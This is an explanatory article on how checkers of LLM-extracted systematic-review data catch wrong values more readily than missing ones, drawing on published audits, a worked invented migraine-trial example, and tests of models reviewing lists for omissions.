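# Errors of omission and commission in checking machine-extracted study data

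## How study data are extracted and checked, and what can go wrong

In a systematic review, reviewers try to find every study bearing on a question, such as whether a drug prevents migraine, and combine the findings. They write down their question and methods in a protocol, search for studies, copy the facts they need from each study report into a structured table, and then summarise the table, often by meta-analysis, which pools the numbers from several studies into one estimate. The copying step is called data extraction. Every later step relies on the table, so extraction errors tend to end up in the results. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) note in *Chapter 5* of the handbook published by Cochrane, a review organisation, that peer reviewers, editors and readers rarely detect these errors.

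Large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, now often extract the data from study reports first, and a person then checks the results. The checker can compare a displayed value with the report, but if the model never extracted an item, there is no value to compare. Checkers may therefore miss absent items more often than wrong ones. Testing this requires deciding what counts as a mistake and whether the model or the checker made it.

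### What goes into the table

Li and colleagues list what reviewers should consider collecting, including the study's design, who took part, what each group received, who funded it, the outcomes measured and the results. Each outcome has five parts: the domain (for example, anxiety), the instrument (the Hamilton Anxiety Rating Scale), the metric (change from baseline), the method of summarising it (mean and standard deviation) and the timing (eight weeks).

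Results then repeat for every group, outcome and time point. Suppose a trial has two groups, three outcomes and two time points, and each combination needs three numbers (people analysed, mean, standard deviation). That makes 36 data items, or individual facts to extract. Separate results for men and women add another 72. Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues built forms for a trial of extraction methods (*Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, 2016). The forms had a median of 121 items, with a range of 71 to 176.

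Many items belong to a closed list, which the reviewers fix before anyone opens the study report, such as the number of people randomised, mean age, and responders at 12 weeks. Each of these has a cell to fill in. Other items belong to an open list, whose members someone has to discover in the report. Adverse events are the main example. A team can decide to collect all serious adverse events, but it can't know in advance that a particular trial had a liver injury. Li and colleagues advise reviewers to collect results only for the outcomes in their protocol, but also to stay alert to important unexpected findings, particularly serious adverse effects. In practice, that means keeping both lists.

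Keyword search is of limited help with open lists because trial reports use different words for similar symptoms, such as "tiredness", "fatigue" and "lethargy". Li and colleagues warn that searching the text does not replace reading it.

### The three usual workflows

In double extraction, two people independently fill in the form for the same study, compare their answers and settle any differences, if necessary with a third person. Cochrane requires this for outcome data and calls it "highly desirable" for study characteristics. The comparison has a fair chance of catching a missing item, such as a row for liver injury that only one extractor included. It can't catch an item that both extractors missed because they stopped reading before the supplement.

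Agreement between two people is also weaker evidence of correctness than it may seem. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had postgraduate students extract adverse-event counts from 20 trials and then cross-check them in pairs. Before the cross-check, 52% of the extractions had a numerical error and 10% had a mismatching error (roughly, numbers assigned to the wrong group). Afterwards, numerical errors had fallen to 30%, but mismatching errors had not fallen and stood at 13%. Each trial needed only four numbers, each with its own cell, so the exercise could not have produced a missing row.

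An earlier comparison cited by Saldanha and colleagues found that double extraction took about 50% longer than having one person extract and another verify, but that verification left about 20% more errors. In their protocol for verification, the less experienced member of a pair completes the form. The more experienced member then opens it, changes any answer that seems wrong, and can ask for a discussion. In one version, software also pins each answer to the place in the article that supports it. The pins make a displayed value quick to check, but there is no pin for an item that nobody extracted.

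The verifier's job looks much the same when a model extracts the data instead of a person, though the model may make different errors. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, describe a system at the UK Health Security Agency. Software cuts an article into chunks and turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each field in the form, it selects the chunks that best match the question and passes them to the model, which extracts and summarises the answer. If the relevant passage isn't among those chunks, the model can wrongly report that there are no relevant data.

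In *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025) tested having a model extract data and a human reviewer verify the results in ongoing reviews. According to their preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, they used versions of Claude in six reviews.

Verification probably varies a lot in practice. *Beyond Mechanical Load*, a 2025 review of sports tendon injuries, used a language model to help structure its extraction tables. Two reviewers then "manually cross-checked each entry against the original publications", and they report confirming completeness as well as accuracy. But checking each entry doesn't establish completeness, because missing items have no entries. Someone must also search the publications for data that aren't in the table.

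Some hybrid methods keep an independent human reading. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that a model replace the second human extractor, and that the second person instead reconcile differences between the model's extraction and the first person's. Simmons and colleagues suggest something similar for full systematic reviews and reserve the model-first version for rapid reviews. These hybrids are closer to double extraction than to verification, because someone reads the study report without seeing the model's table.

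### One trial report and four mistakes

In an invented trial, 240 adults with migraine took either a new tablet or a placebo for 12 weeks, 120 in each group. The investigators published an article, which includes a flow diagram of participants, and a separate supplement. A review needs 20 data items from these documents. A model extracts 17 of them correctly and makes four mistakes.

The first error is a wrong event count. In the article's results table, 54 people on the tablet had their headache days cut by half, but the extraction has 45. To find this error, the checker only has to compare the extracted number with the right cell in the table.

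The extraction also contains an invented subgroup result, a row stating that 38 of 80 women on the tablet responded. The investigators balanced the two groups by sex but reported no results by sex, so the checker can find no passage to support the number. To reject the row properly, the checker has to look everywhere a subgroup result might be, in the text, the tables and the supplement. That is more work than correcting the event count, but at least the checker can see from the row that a search is needed and what to search for. Simmons and colleagues found something similar when their prompt asked for any relevant subgroups, as the model sometimes inferred subgroups that the study did not describe.

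Both are errors of commission in the extraction, meaning that it states something the study report does not support. Helms Andersen and colleagues also found errors of commission in which a real value was given the wrong label, or a calculation was done correctly on the wrong inputs. A checker has to redo such a calculation, because its result may not appear in the article.

Conversely, an omission in the extraction occurs when the study report gives a relevant data item that the extraction lacks. For example, the supplement to the invented trial describes one person on the tablet who went into hospital with acute liver injury, a serious adverse event, but the extraction has no row for liver injury. The checker sees a list of adverse events, including nausea and dizziness, and every entry is correct. To find the mistake, the checker must know that there is a supplement, open it, and read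 it to find out which serious adverse events happened in the trial. Comparing the existing cells with their sources will reveal the omission only if the checker happens to come across the case while looking for something else.

The remaining mistake is a false "not reported". The model entered it in the cell for the number of people who stopped taking the tablet because of side effects, but that number is nine and appears only in the flow diagram. This is an omission, because the extraction lacks an item that the report contains. It also resembles the wrong event count, because the form displays a false claim. A checker can test the "45" against one cell of one table, but "not reported" is a claim about the whole report. Finding the nine is enough to refute it, while confirming it would require a search through the article and supplement. Because true and false instances look identical, a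 checker who wants to test every "not reported" has to run that search for each one, or do one full reading with all of them in mind.

The design of the form affects how often this happens. Li and colleagues advise against questions that an extractor can leave blank, and recommend options such as "not reported" and "cannot tell". This is sensible for a human extractor because it forces a decision, but with a model it may replace a blank, which a checker could notice, with something that looks like a finding. Studies don't always distinguish blanks from answers such as "not reported". Simmons and colleagues use a single "missing data" class, covering 8 of 173 fields, for cases where the model returned nothing and cases where it marked the information as absent.

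People make these errors too. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) summarises an experiment in which human extractors had median inaccuracy rates of about 14–16% and median omission rates of 10–12%, with little difference between novices and experienced extractors.

### The other meaning of omission and commission

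Research on automation bias uses "omission" and "commission" in a different sense. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who define this bias as using automated cues "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A person using an automated aid makes an omission error by failing to act because the aid gave no prompt, and a commission error by following the aid when it is wrong. In data extraction, omissions and commissions are errors in the extracted table, present before anyone checks it.

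The two pairs often line up, but not always:

| Mistake in the extraction | What the checker does | Human error |
|---|---|---|
| Commission: wrong count or invented result | Accepts the displayed value | Commission: follows the aid |
| Commission: wrong count, in software that highlights doubtful cells but not this one | Skips the cell because it has no highlight | Omission: no prompt, no action |
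| Omission: false "not reported" | Accepts the cell and doesn't search | Both: follows a false claim, and so fails to look |
| Omission: missing row | Doesn't look for further events | Omission: no prompt, no action |

This affects how far results from one field apply to the other. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, counted an omission error when a medical student failed to notice a dangerous prescription, including when the software had raised no alert. But the drug was still in the list in front of the student, and only the warning was missing. With the liver injury, both the warning and the fact are missing from the screen, which is a different and arguably harder situation. From here on, "omission" and "commission" on their own refer to the extraction.

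### Scoring the example

Errors of omission lower sensitivity, also called recall, which is the share of required data items that were extracted. Errors of commission lower positive predictive value, also called precision, which is the share of extracted data items that are correct.

The table for the migraine trial should contain 20 items. The extraction has 17 of them right and the event count wrong, and it omits the number who stopped treatment and the liver injury. It also includes the invented subgroup result, which brings the number of extracted items to 19. A cell marked "not reported" supplies no value, so it doesn't count as an extracted item.

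- Sensitivity = 18 / 20 = 90%
- Positive predictive value = 17 / 19 ≈ 89%

Suppose a checker checks every displayed value correctly but never tests the "not reported" entry and never opens the supplement. The checker corrects the 45 to 54 and deletes the subgroup row. Positive predictive value rises to 18/18, or 100%, but sensitivity is still 90%, and the review still lacks the one serious harm in the trial.

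Scoring rules differ between studies, and the differences affect the results. A stricter rule, which counts an item as found only if its value is right, would put the original sensitivity at 17/20, or 85%. Helms Andersen and colleagues tested ChatGPT and a research tool called Elicit on 90 extractions each. They counted an extraction that lacked one data point as a true positive, one that lacked several as a false positive, and only one with no data at all as a false negative. Elicit therefore had no false negatives, although six of its 90 extractions lacked something. Its precision and recall are both 92.2% (83 out of 90), and neither figure measures missing data separately.

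Both measures also depend on a reference standard, the adjudicated set of correct items, usually compiled by people, against which researchers score an extraction. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a 2026 orthopaedics study, two medical students extracted data independently and resolved their conflicts, and a surgical resident then verified the consolidated file. If both students overlook a supplement, the resident faces the same difficulty as any other checker, and a model that finds the liver injury may be marked down for it. Saldanha and colleagues avoid that penalty by not scoring extra items as errors, but an invented subgroup result outside their reference standard would also go unscored.

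### The hypothesis, and what would confirm it

The hypothesis to be tested is that checkers catch a larger share of the errors of commission in an extraction (wrong displayed values) than of the errors of omission (missing values).

It could easily be false that checkers catch wrong values more readily than missing ones. A checker who has already verified forty correct numbers may start to accept plausible ones without careful checking. An experienced reviewer may also notice omissions because they know what to expect. For example, someone who knows that related drugs harm the liver will wonder why the table has no row for liver harm, even though no displayed value prompts the question.

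To compare fairly how well checkers catch omissions and commissions, researchers need the number of each before checking as well as after, with the same checkers working on the same material. Counts taken only after checking can mislead. If an extraction begins with 30 omissions and 10 commissions and the checker finds half of each, 15 omissions and 5 commissions remain, even though the checker was equally good at both. Researchers can get the earlier counts by planting errors, or by adjudicating a real extraction before the checkers see it. They should score false "not reported" cells separately, because putting them in either class could bias the result. They also need the false-alarm rate, the share of error-free material that a checker wrongly flags, because a checker who challenges every cell will catch every wrong value.

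Lyell and colleagues used a similar design to study prescribing. Each of their 120 students worked through nine prescribing scenarios, some with correct alerts, some with incorrect ones and some with none. In the incorrect condition, the software failed to flag a real prescribing error and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, so each student faced both kinds of failure. The scenarios without alerts served as the control, and a study of data extraction needs an equivalent. Anyone may easily miss liver injuries reported in supplements, so only a comparison with people who extract from the same reports without a model's table can show whether the table made the checkers stop looking.

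## How often machine extraction gets values wrong and how often it misses them

Several research groups have compared a model's uncorrected extractions with a reference standard and sorted the errors by type. In most of these audits, missing and incomplete data outnumber wrong values, sometimes by ten to one, but in a few, wrong values are at least as common. The balance depends heavily on which fields the researchers chose and how they scored partial answers. Almost all the audits used a fixed list of fields, so they could not detect a missing row.

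### Early tests

*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) describes a proof of concept with Claude 2. The researchers chose ten published drug trials and asked the model for 16 data items from each. Of the 160 items, 157 were in the articles, and Claude 2 extracted 151 of these correctly. It also correctly reported that the other three were absent. Its six errors were four missed items, one wrongly rounded standard deviation, and one answer that gave a wrong dose and invented data for a treatment group.

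That is an error rate of under 4%, but six errors are far too few to establish a ratio of missing to wrong values. When the team reran the same prompts four weeks later, the error rate was similar, though all but one of the errors were on different items. The test also provided little evidence about how often the model invents values, since only three items had a gap it could have filled with one. Claude 2's answers also exposed 21 minor errors in the human reference.

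Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?*, ran a much larger benchmark, testing Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 trials from six published meta-analyses. They tried four methods, including a generic prompt, prompts tailored to each topic, and merging the three models' answers. Gemini compared each field with the human reference and labelled it correct, missing or "hallucinated", a label that also covered ordinary wrong values, wrong units and vague answers. Two people relabelled a sample of 900 fields, and their labels matched Gemini's on 96%.

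The models made about 22,200 errors on the benchmark. In 88% of these the model failed to extract the field, and in 10% it gave an incorrect value. The total pools all combinations of model and method, so one hard-to-find number in one trial can count up to twelve times. But the imbalance also appears when the combinations are scored separately. For statistical results, such as means and effect sizes, recall ranged from 0.21 to 0.76 depending on the model and method, while precision was typically above 0.75.

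### Incomplete answers from Elicit, ChatGPT and GPT-5

Helms Andersen and colleagues found errors in 24 of 180 extractions when they tested Elicit and ChatGPT. Fifteen of the 24 extractions were incomplete, two were empty and seven contained something wrong. In four cases, the human extractors had used software to read values off a graph, and a tool that missed only those values still got full marks.

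*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) compared Elicit's answers on seven variables in 20 trials with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a German-language nursing platform. Of the 140 answers, 64 agreed with the human summary but lacked important information, and only six were wrong. For the effects of the intervention, which meta-analyses pool, 19 of the 20 answers were incomplete.

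However, in 41 cases Elicit gave correct information that the human reviewers had left out, so "incomplete" in this study partly means that the tool and the reviewer chose different details. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* reports the same problem with newer models. GPT-5's long answers about papers on microbes and cancer contained 67 omissions, relative to what experts had written, and no inventions or distortions. But they also contained 62 additions that the papers supported and the experts had not included. Most of the omissions about findings were minor, while those about methods mattered more.

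### Larger audits from 2026

In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 36 studies used in a Japanese sepsis guideline. Each model had to fill 504 cells with background information and 208 with outcome data. Two reviewers classified each error as missing, incorrect, fabricated or other.

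In the first session with the standard prompt, the three models together missed 224 outcome values and gave 22 that were incorrect or fabricated. Gemini missed 136 of these, but the other two models also missed far more values than they got wrong. For background information, the two kinds of error were about equally common, with 74 missing and 78 incorrect or fabricated. The scoring rules contribute to this difference between outcomes and background information, because a background cell passed if roughly 80% of its information was right, which hides small omissions, whereas an outcome cell passed only if its numbers had no issues.

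*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* summarises a two-year programme that covered 51,352 data points. Median completeness was 92% and median accuracy was 100%. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. The AI systems worked under expert oversight, so a model working alone may have different error rates. The gaps in completeness are still worrying, because a checker can also easily overlook subgroup results and non-significant findings.

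Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery in young patients, with 48 fields per study, or 384 in all. The categories in their results add up to 328 correct answers (85%), 31 partially correct and 25 incorrect for GPT-5.2, and 326, 37 and 21 for Gemini 3 Pro. Most partially correct answers lacked a minor detail, such as the range that should accompany a mean. The results do not separate values that were missing altogether from other incorrect answers.

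The two models tended to fail on the same fields. The paper reports that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the categories in its results table add up to 339 (88.3%). Comparing two models may miss some omissions, because both answers were incomplete in 28 fields.

### Audits in which wrong values are as common or more common

In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (health economics and outcomes research), Wang-Silvanto, Jajoo and colleagues (2026) used Nested Knowledge, a commercial review platform, to extract data on the costs of advanced pancreatic cancer. A reviewer compared each answer with data people had extracted earlier. On average, 72.93% of items were correct, 13.35% incorrect, 5.28% incomplete and 7.92% missing, and the reviewers found no invented data. The paper doesn't give the total number of items, but the percentages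 are consistent with 78 items in each of 17 articles, which would mean 177 incorrect, 70 incomplete and 105 missing.

Wrong values clearly outnumber missing ones in this study, but the two rates are almost equal, at 13.35% and 13.20%, if incomplete answers count as omissions. Error rates also differ widely between fields. For patient characteristics, 17.86% of items were missing and 8.93% were incorrect. For costs, 25.37% were incorrect, which the researchers think may be because studies report costs inconsistently.

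The public health pipeline that Simmons and colleagues built around Llama 3-70B is a clearer exception. Across 173 fields from 24 articles, 21% of the answers had major errors, 1.2% were invented, and 4.6% were classed as missing. Another 28% had minor errors, which included small omissions. The model usually erred by returning too much. It inferred subgroups, took interventions and outcomes from passages about future research, and gave the manuscript's acceptance date as the study period.

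*Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Evidence Synthesis in Neuroimaging AI* (Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues, 2026) also found that most errors were wrong answers rather than omissions. The study asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro for 22 fields from each of 91 articles about AI for brain imaging. Overall accuracy was 46–56%. Omissions, meaning answers of "not reported" where the reference had a value, made up between 2.7% and 10.5% of each model's errors.

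The scoring inflates the number of wrong answers, so this is weaker evidence against the usual pattern than it looks. An answer had to match the reference exactly, apart from some standardised abbreviations and number formats. For the main performance result of each article, all four models scored 0%, largely because they wrote numbers differently or reported more or fewer of them. When the researchers accepted equivalent answers, the models were right for 89–98% of articles. Even the journal's name matched in only about a third of cases, and the models probably didn't misread it that often.

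The table gives the counts of errors from the audits that allow it. "Other" errors are left out.

| Audit | Items scored | Wrong or invented | Incomplete | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner: Claude 2 | 160 | 2 | No separate class | 4 |
| Helms Andersen and colleagues: Elicit and ChatGPT | 180 | 7 | 15 | 2 |
| Bianchi and colleagues: Elicit | 140 | 6 | 64 | No separate class |
| Oami and colleagues: three models, outcomes | 624 | 22 | No separate class | 224 |
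| Oami and colleagues: three models, background | 1,512 | 78 | No separate class | 74 |
| Vivekanantha and colleagues: GPT-5.2 | 384 | 25 | 31 | Counted as wrong |
| Wang-Silvanto and colleagues: Nested Knowledge | 1,326 (inferred) | 177 | 70 | 105 |
| Simmons and colleagues: Llama 3-70B | 173 | 39 | 48 (all minor errors) | 8 |
| Sulaimanov and colleagues: GPT-5.2 | 2,002 | 971 | Counted as wrong | 101 |

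### Why the balance varies

The same error can be classified differently depending only on the scoring rule. Suppose a model correctly extracts the mean age of the participants and its standard deviation but leaves out the range. Vivekanantha and colleagues would mark this partially correct, and Wang-Silvanto and colleagues would probably call it incomplete. Helms Andersen and colleagues would count it as a success, because only one data point is missing. Sulaimanov and colleagues, who require an exact match, would mark it wrong. Under all four rules, the checker still has to notice that the range is missing.

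The type of field also affects which errors a model makes. When a field is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a study had an external dataset, the model can hardly leave anything out, so nearly all its errors will be wrong answers. The neuroimaging form had many fields like this, and others that required a judgement, such as whether the risk of data leakage (test data contaminating the training data) was low, moderate or high. A form full of event counts at several time points gives a model many more chances to miss something. This would explain why the sepsis audit found so many more omissions among outcomes than among background items.

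Omissions also depend on which parts of a study report the software can read. *meta-pipe* (2026), which describes a system meant to automate a whole review, warns that the system cannot reliably extract data from figures, supplements or complex tables that run over several pages, so data in those places will tend to be missed. It also lists errors in the data the system does find, such as reading from the wrong table, or confusing results for everyone randomised with results for those who followed the protocol. When Bianchi and colleagues tested Elicit, it could not read figures such as flow diagrams, which are often where a trial reports how many people dropped out. Tools also differ in where they make errors. In the comparison by Helms Andersen and colleagues, most of the errors that only ChatGPT made involved running text, and most of those that only Elicit made involved tables.

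The wording of the prompt has a large effect on how many values a model misses. In their benchmark, Li, Mathrani and Susnjak used a generic prompt that requested relevant outcomes without naming them. When they named the outcomes, such as bone density at the hip and spine, recall rose by about 15 percentage points on average and precision fell by less than one. Some of the omissions under the generic prompt therefore occurred because it didn't specify which outcomes the reviewers wanted. Naming the outcomes is easy, but it only helps with those the reviewers already know to ask for.

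Asking a model to check its own answer for problems is less dependable. In the same benchmark, this raised recall by less than two points. In the first session of the sepsis audit, it cut Gemini's missing outcome values from 136 to 73, but ChatGPT's rose from 62 to 77 and Claude's from 26 to 41.

Models also differ in how readily they give an answer when unsure. In the neuroimaging audit, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonar Pro were about equally accurate, but Claude wrongly answered "not reported" 26 times and Sonar Pro 80 times. Claude gave more wrong values instead. If checkers do catch wrong values more easily than missing ones, they may work better with a model that guesses, even though it is no more accurate.

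Quoting a single error rate for a model is therefore risky. GPT-5.2 was fully correct on 85% of fields in the orthopaedics study, where the researchers set it to reason at length and accepted equivalent wording. It scored 46.5% in the neuroimaging study, where its reasoning mode was off and answers had to match exactly. The two studies also extracted different fields. The newest models in these audits, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from late 2025, so current models may well have lower error rates.

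### What a fixed list of fields leaves out

The correct table for the invented migraine trial has 20 items, including the liver injury described in the supplement. A benchmark with a closed list would probably have only the other 19. Of those 19, the extraction omits one, the number of people who stopped treatment, so its omission rate on that benchmark would be 5%.

If the supplement described ten serious adverse events instead of one, and the extraction had no row for any of them, the benchmark's omission rate would still be 5%. The true rate, however, would be 11 out of 29, or 38%.

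Real benchmarks work similarly. The reference standard of Li, Mathrani and Susnjak contained only the measurements and outcomes that the six meta-analyses used in their calculations. The primary outcome of one diabetes meta-analysis was a single index of insulin resistance. If a trial also reported an outcome that the meta-analysis didn't use, omitting it did not lower a model's score. Wang-Silvanto and colleagues built their prompts to mirror the items in the earlier human review, so an item that the human team had not collected could not count as missing.

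These studies therefore mostly count false "not reported" entries, blank cells and incomplete answers as omissions. They largely leave out missing rows, so the published omission rates could be far too low for reviews that need open-ended lists of harms or subgroups.

Some closed forms contain open lists within a single cell. The orthopaedics form had a cell for all the other procedures that patients had during surgery. As Vivekanantha and colleagues point out, a table may list the common ones while a line in the text mentions a few patients who had something else. A model that overlooks that line is graded "partially correct", although it has in effect missed a row. The public health form had one field for all of a study's outcomes. None of the 24 answers in that field counted as missing, but only one was fully accurate. A model could leave out an entire outcome there without its answer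 being counted as missing.

### Attempts to score an open list

*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) comes closest to an open-list audit. An expert read 52 papers from five fields, including medicine and civil engineering, and recorded every statistical association each paper reported, significant or not. This produced 1,147 effect sizes. The medical papers had a median of 35 each, and one had 78.

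Tan and D'Souza then asked GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL, an open-weight model, to list the associations. A complete row had to contain both variables in the right roles, the statistical method, any conditions and the effect size. When the models worked on one paper at a time, average recall was 0.45 for papers with one to five rows and 0.32 for papers with 31 or more. For several of the densest papers, the models produced no correct rows. This suggests that models leave out a larger share when there is more to extract. The two-year programme also found lower completeness in studies with dense data.

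The levels themselves are less trustworthy. Tan and D'Souza also report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.00 for complete rows, which is hard to reconcile with a recall of 0.32 or more unless almost every row the models produced was wrong. Their strict matching can also count one mistake as both kinds of error. If a model finds an association but attaches the wrong effect size, the wrong row lowers precision and the absence of the right row lowers recall. In two of the tasks, about a fifth of the incorrect rows had mistakes of this kind, pairing real variables with the wrong method, effect size or condition. Low recall in this study therefore doesn't show how often the models missed an association entirely.

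*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) describes a smaller test on ten sources from a complex scoping review, which maps the research on a topic. The model extracted both citation details and key findings. Compared with a human reviewer's extraction, its precision was above 90% and its recall below 25%, so its output was mostly correct but missed more than three-quarters of what the reviewer had extracted. People can disagree about which findings are key, so some of the low recall may again reflect the model choosing different findings.

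Neither test involved adverse events or subgroup results, the lists that matter most in a review of treatments. To measure missing rows directly, researchers would have to read a set of trial reports with their supplements, list every adverse event and subgroup result, and count how many a model failed to extract. None of these audits did that. Vivekanantha and colleagues, whose results are among the best for recent models, caution that performance may differ for complex subgroup analyses and adverse events.

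## Why a missing item is harder to check: a formal argument and tests on language models

A checker can test any listed item by looking it up in the source, but looking up listed items cannot show that the list is complete. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* and test it by planting errors in lists for language models to review. In their experiments, and in a larger one on clinical notes, models caught wrong content much more often than missing content. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the source and then looked for each one, but they still overlooked most omissions. Nearly all of these tests used word lists or clinical notes, so they provide only indirect evidence about data extraction.

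### The argument

Suppose a trial report describes eight kinds of adverse event: nausea, dizziness, fatigue, dry mouth, insomnia, rash, fainting and liver injury. These eight are the true set, S*. A model extracts the first six and adds hair loss, which nobody in the trial had. Its seven entries are the produced set, Ŝ. Both sets come from a larger space of candidates, V, such as a dictionary of 500 terms for symptoms and illnesses.

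The model's errors are the differences between the two sets:

- Ŝ \ S*, the entries that don't belong, contains hair loss. This is an error of commission.
- S* \ Ŝ, the members that the model left out, contains fainting and liver injury. These are errors of omission.

A hypothetical reviewer can name any candidate and learn, without error, whether it belongs to S*. The reviewer asks about all seven entries, learns that only hair loss does not belong, and deletes it. One question was enough to find that error, and seven are enough to find every wrongly included entry.

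But those seven answers give no information about the other 493 terms. If the six confirmed events were the only ones in the trial, the reviewer would have received the same answers. To tell the two situations apart, the reviewer has to ask about fainting or liver injury, neither of which is on the list. A reviewer who went through the unlisted terms in random order would need about 165 questions on average to find the first missing event, and about 330 to find both. Even then, any term the reviewer hadn't asked about could be a ninth event.

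The argument assumes that the reviewer can ask fewer questions than there are unlisted candidates and has no independent information about the size or coverage of S*. If the report stated that eight kinds of event occurred, the reviewer would know that two were missing, though not which two. Some trial reports give totals of this sort, such as the number of serious adverse events in each group.

Chen and colleagues also show that reviewers who only delete entries cannot raise recall. Let Sₜ be the list after t rounds of review and Dₜ the entries deleted in the next round, so that Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ \ Dₜ. If reviewers delete only wrong entries, precision can rise, as it did in the scoring of the migraine trial, but recall stays the same however many rounds follow. Deleting a correct entry would lower recall.

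They report a similar pattern in a system that writes school test questions, where models drafted the answer keys and then reviewed them. Among the faults in the keys, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions. Over rounds of review, wrong inclusions fell and omissions rose. This is weak evidence because an automated evaluator diagnosed the faults, and it repeated only a quarter of its failing verdicts when it graded the same open-answer questions again.

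### How far the argument reaches

A dictionary of 500 terms is a poor model of data extraction, because a checker with the trial report doesn't have to guess. The checker can read it and look in the table for each adverse event the report mentions. The report supplies the candidates that the list lacks, and reading all of it covers the whole space, so the first condition no longer holds. Chen and colleagues accept this limit. They show that a restricted review can't certify a list as complete, but they say plainly that this doesn't stop a reviewer from noticing an omission.

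The two checks still differ in how much work they take. The work of checking entries grows with the length of the table, and that of looking for omissions with the length of the report and its supplement, even if nothing is missing.

Roberts, Bedrick and colleagues (2026) make the same point about tools that summarise patients' records in *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor for LLM-based clinical AI*. A clinician can check a claim by following a link, but the only complete way to find what a summary lacks is to read the full record, which defeats the purpose of the tool. The article is an opinion piece without tests, but it mentions an ongoing interview study. All eight clinicians interviewed so far raised invented content as a concern, and none had thought seriously about omissions until the interviewer mentioned them.

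Rejecting an invented entry can also take more work than the argument implies. "Did anyone have hair loss?" counts as one question, but a checker may have to search the whole report before answering no, as with the invented subgroup result in the migraine trial.

A false "not reported" is easier to check than a missing row, because its cell names the item to look for. The argument applies in full only to missing rows, such as the one for liver injury.

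### Planted errors in word lists

To test the difference, Chen and colleagues used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For each of 240 meanings, they showed a model a definition, an example sentence and a proposed list of words with that meaning. They presented each list in three versions: correct, with two wrong words added, and with two right words removed. The model could reply with words to delete and words to add.

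The reviewers were three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model. The smallest caught 71% of the wrong inclusions and 10% of the omissions, and the middle one caught 86% and 15%, so these two found wrong inclusions six to seven times as often as omissions. The largest caught 86% and 38%. But it also proposed an average of 5.5 additions to lists that were already correct, compared with just over one for the smaller models, so some of its improvement on omissions probably came from guessing more.

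This task resembles the dictionary version of the argument because the model has no document to read and must think of the missing synonyms itself. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second version with GPT-5.1 in which every candidate was visible. The model saw 15 words, a rule such as "contains a double letter", and a proposed list of the words that satisfied it. The model only had to go through the 15 words to find an omission.

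GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the wrong inclusions and 64% of the omissions, so its catch rates were far more balanced than those of the Qwen models. But when the list was correct, it proposed a deletion 64% of the time and an addition 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues subtracted these false-alarm rates from the catch rates, which left 30 percentage points for wrong inclusions and 9 for omissions. The result for omissions was statistically indistinguishable from zero. On the WordNet lists, the same calculation gave 20 points for wrong inclusions and minus 27 for omissions.

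Subtracting false alarms probably makes the omission scores too low. To score a hit, the model had to name a word that the researchers had removed, whereas any addition to a correct list counted as a false alarm. WordNet also lacks some synonyms, so some of the "false" additions may have been right. The rule-based lists don't have this second problem, however. Catch rates alone also don't show how often a model would change a correct list, and a reviewer that would change more than half of them would be of little use.

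Models that reason before answering may do better. In the same paper, when GPT-5.1 had to produce the list itself, its F1 score was 0.67 with reasoning off and 0.98 with it on. Chen and colleagues suggest that reasoning let the model apply the rule to one word at a time. They tested reasoning only when models produced lists or code tests, so its effect on reviewing lists is unknown.

### Missing lines in a copied text

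*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) set models an apparently easier task. It gave them an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed code changes from GitHub. The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on, had an average F1 score of 71%, with 95% on numbers and 87% on poems but only 31% on code changes.

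For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted extra lines into the poems and code and asked three of the models to find them. The models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code. When lines were missing, they scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. The inserted lines came from Harry Potter books, so a model could spot them by their style without consulting the original. A wrong event count in an extraction table can't be spotted this way because it looks like any other event count.

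The researchers suspect the difficulty comes from attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs each part of its input. A missing line leaves nothing in the copy for the model to attend to. Their placeholder test supports this explanation: scores rose by an average of 35.7% when they replaced each removed line with a placeholder. But someone checking an extraction can't insert placeholders without already knowing where the omissions are.

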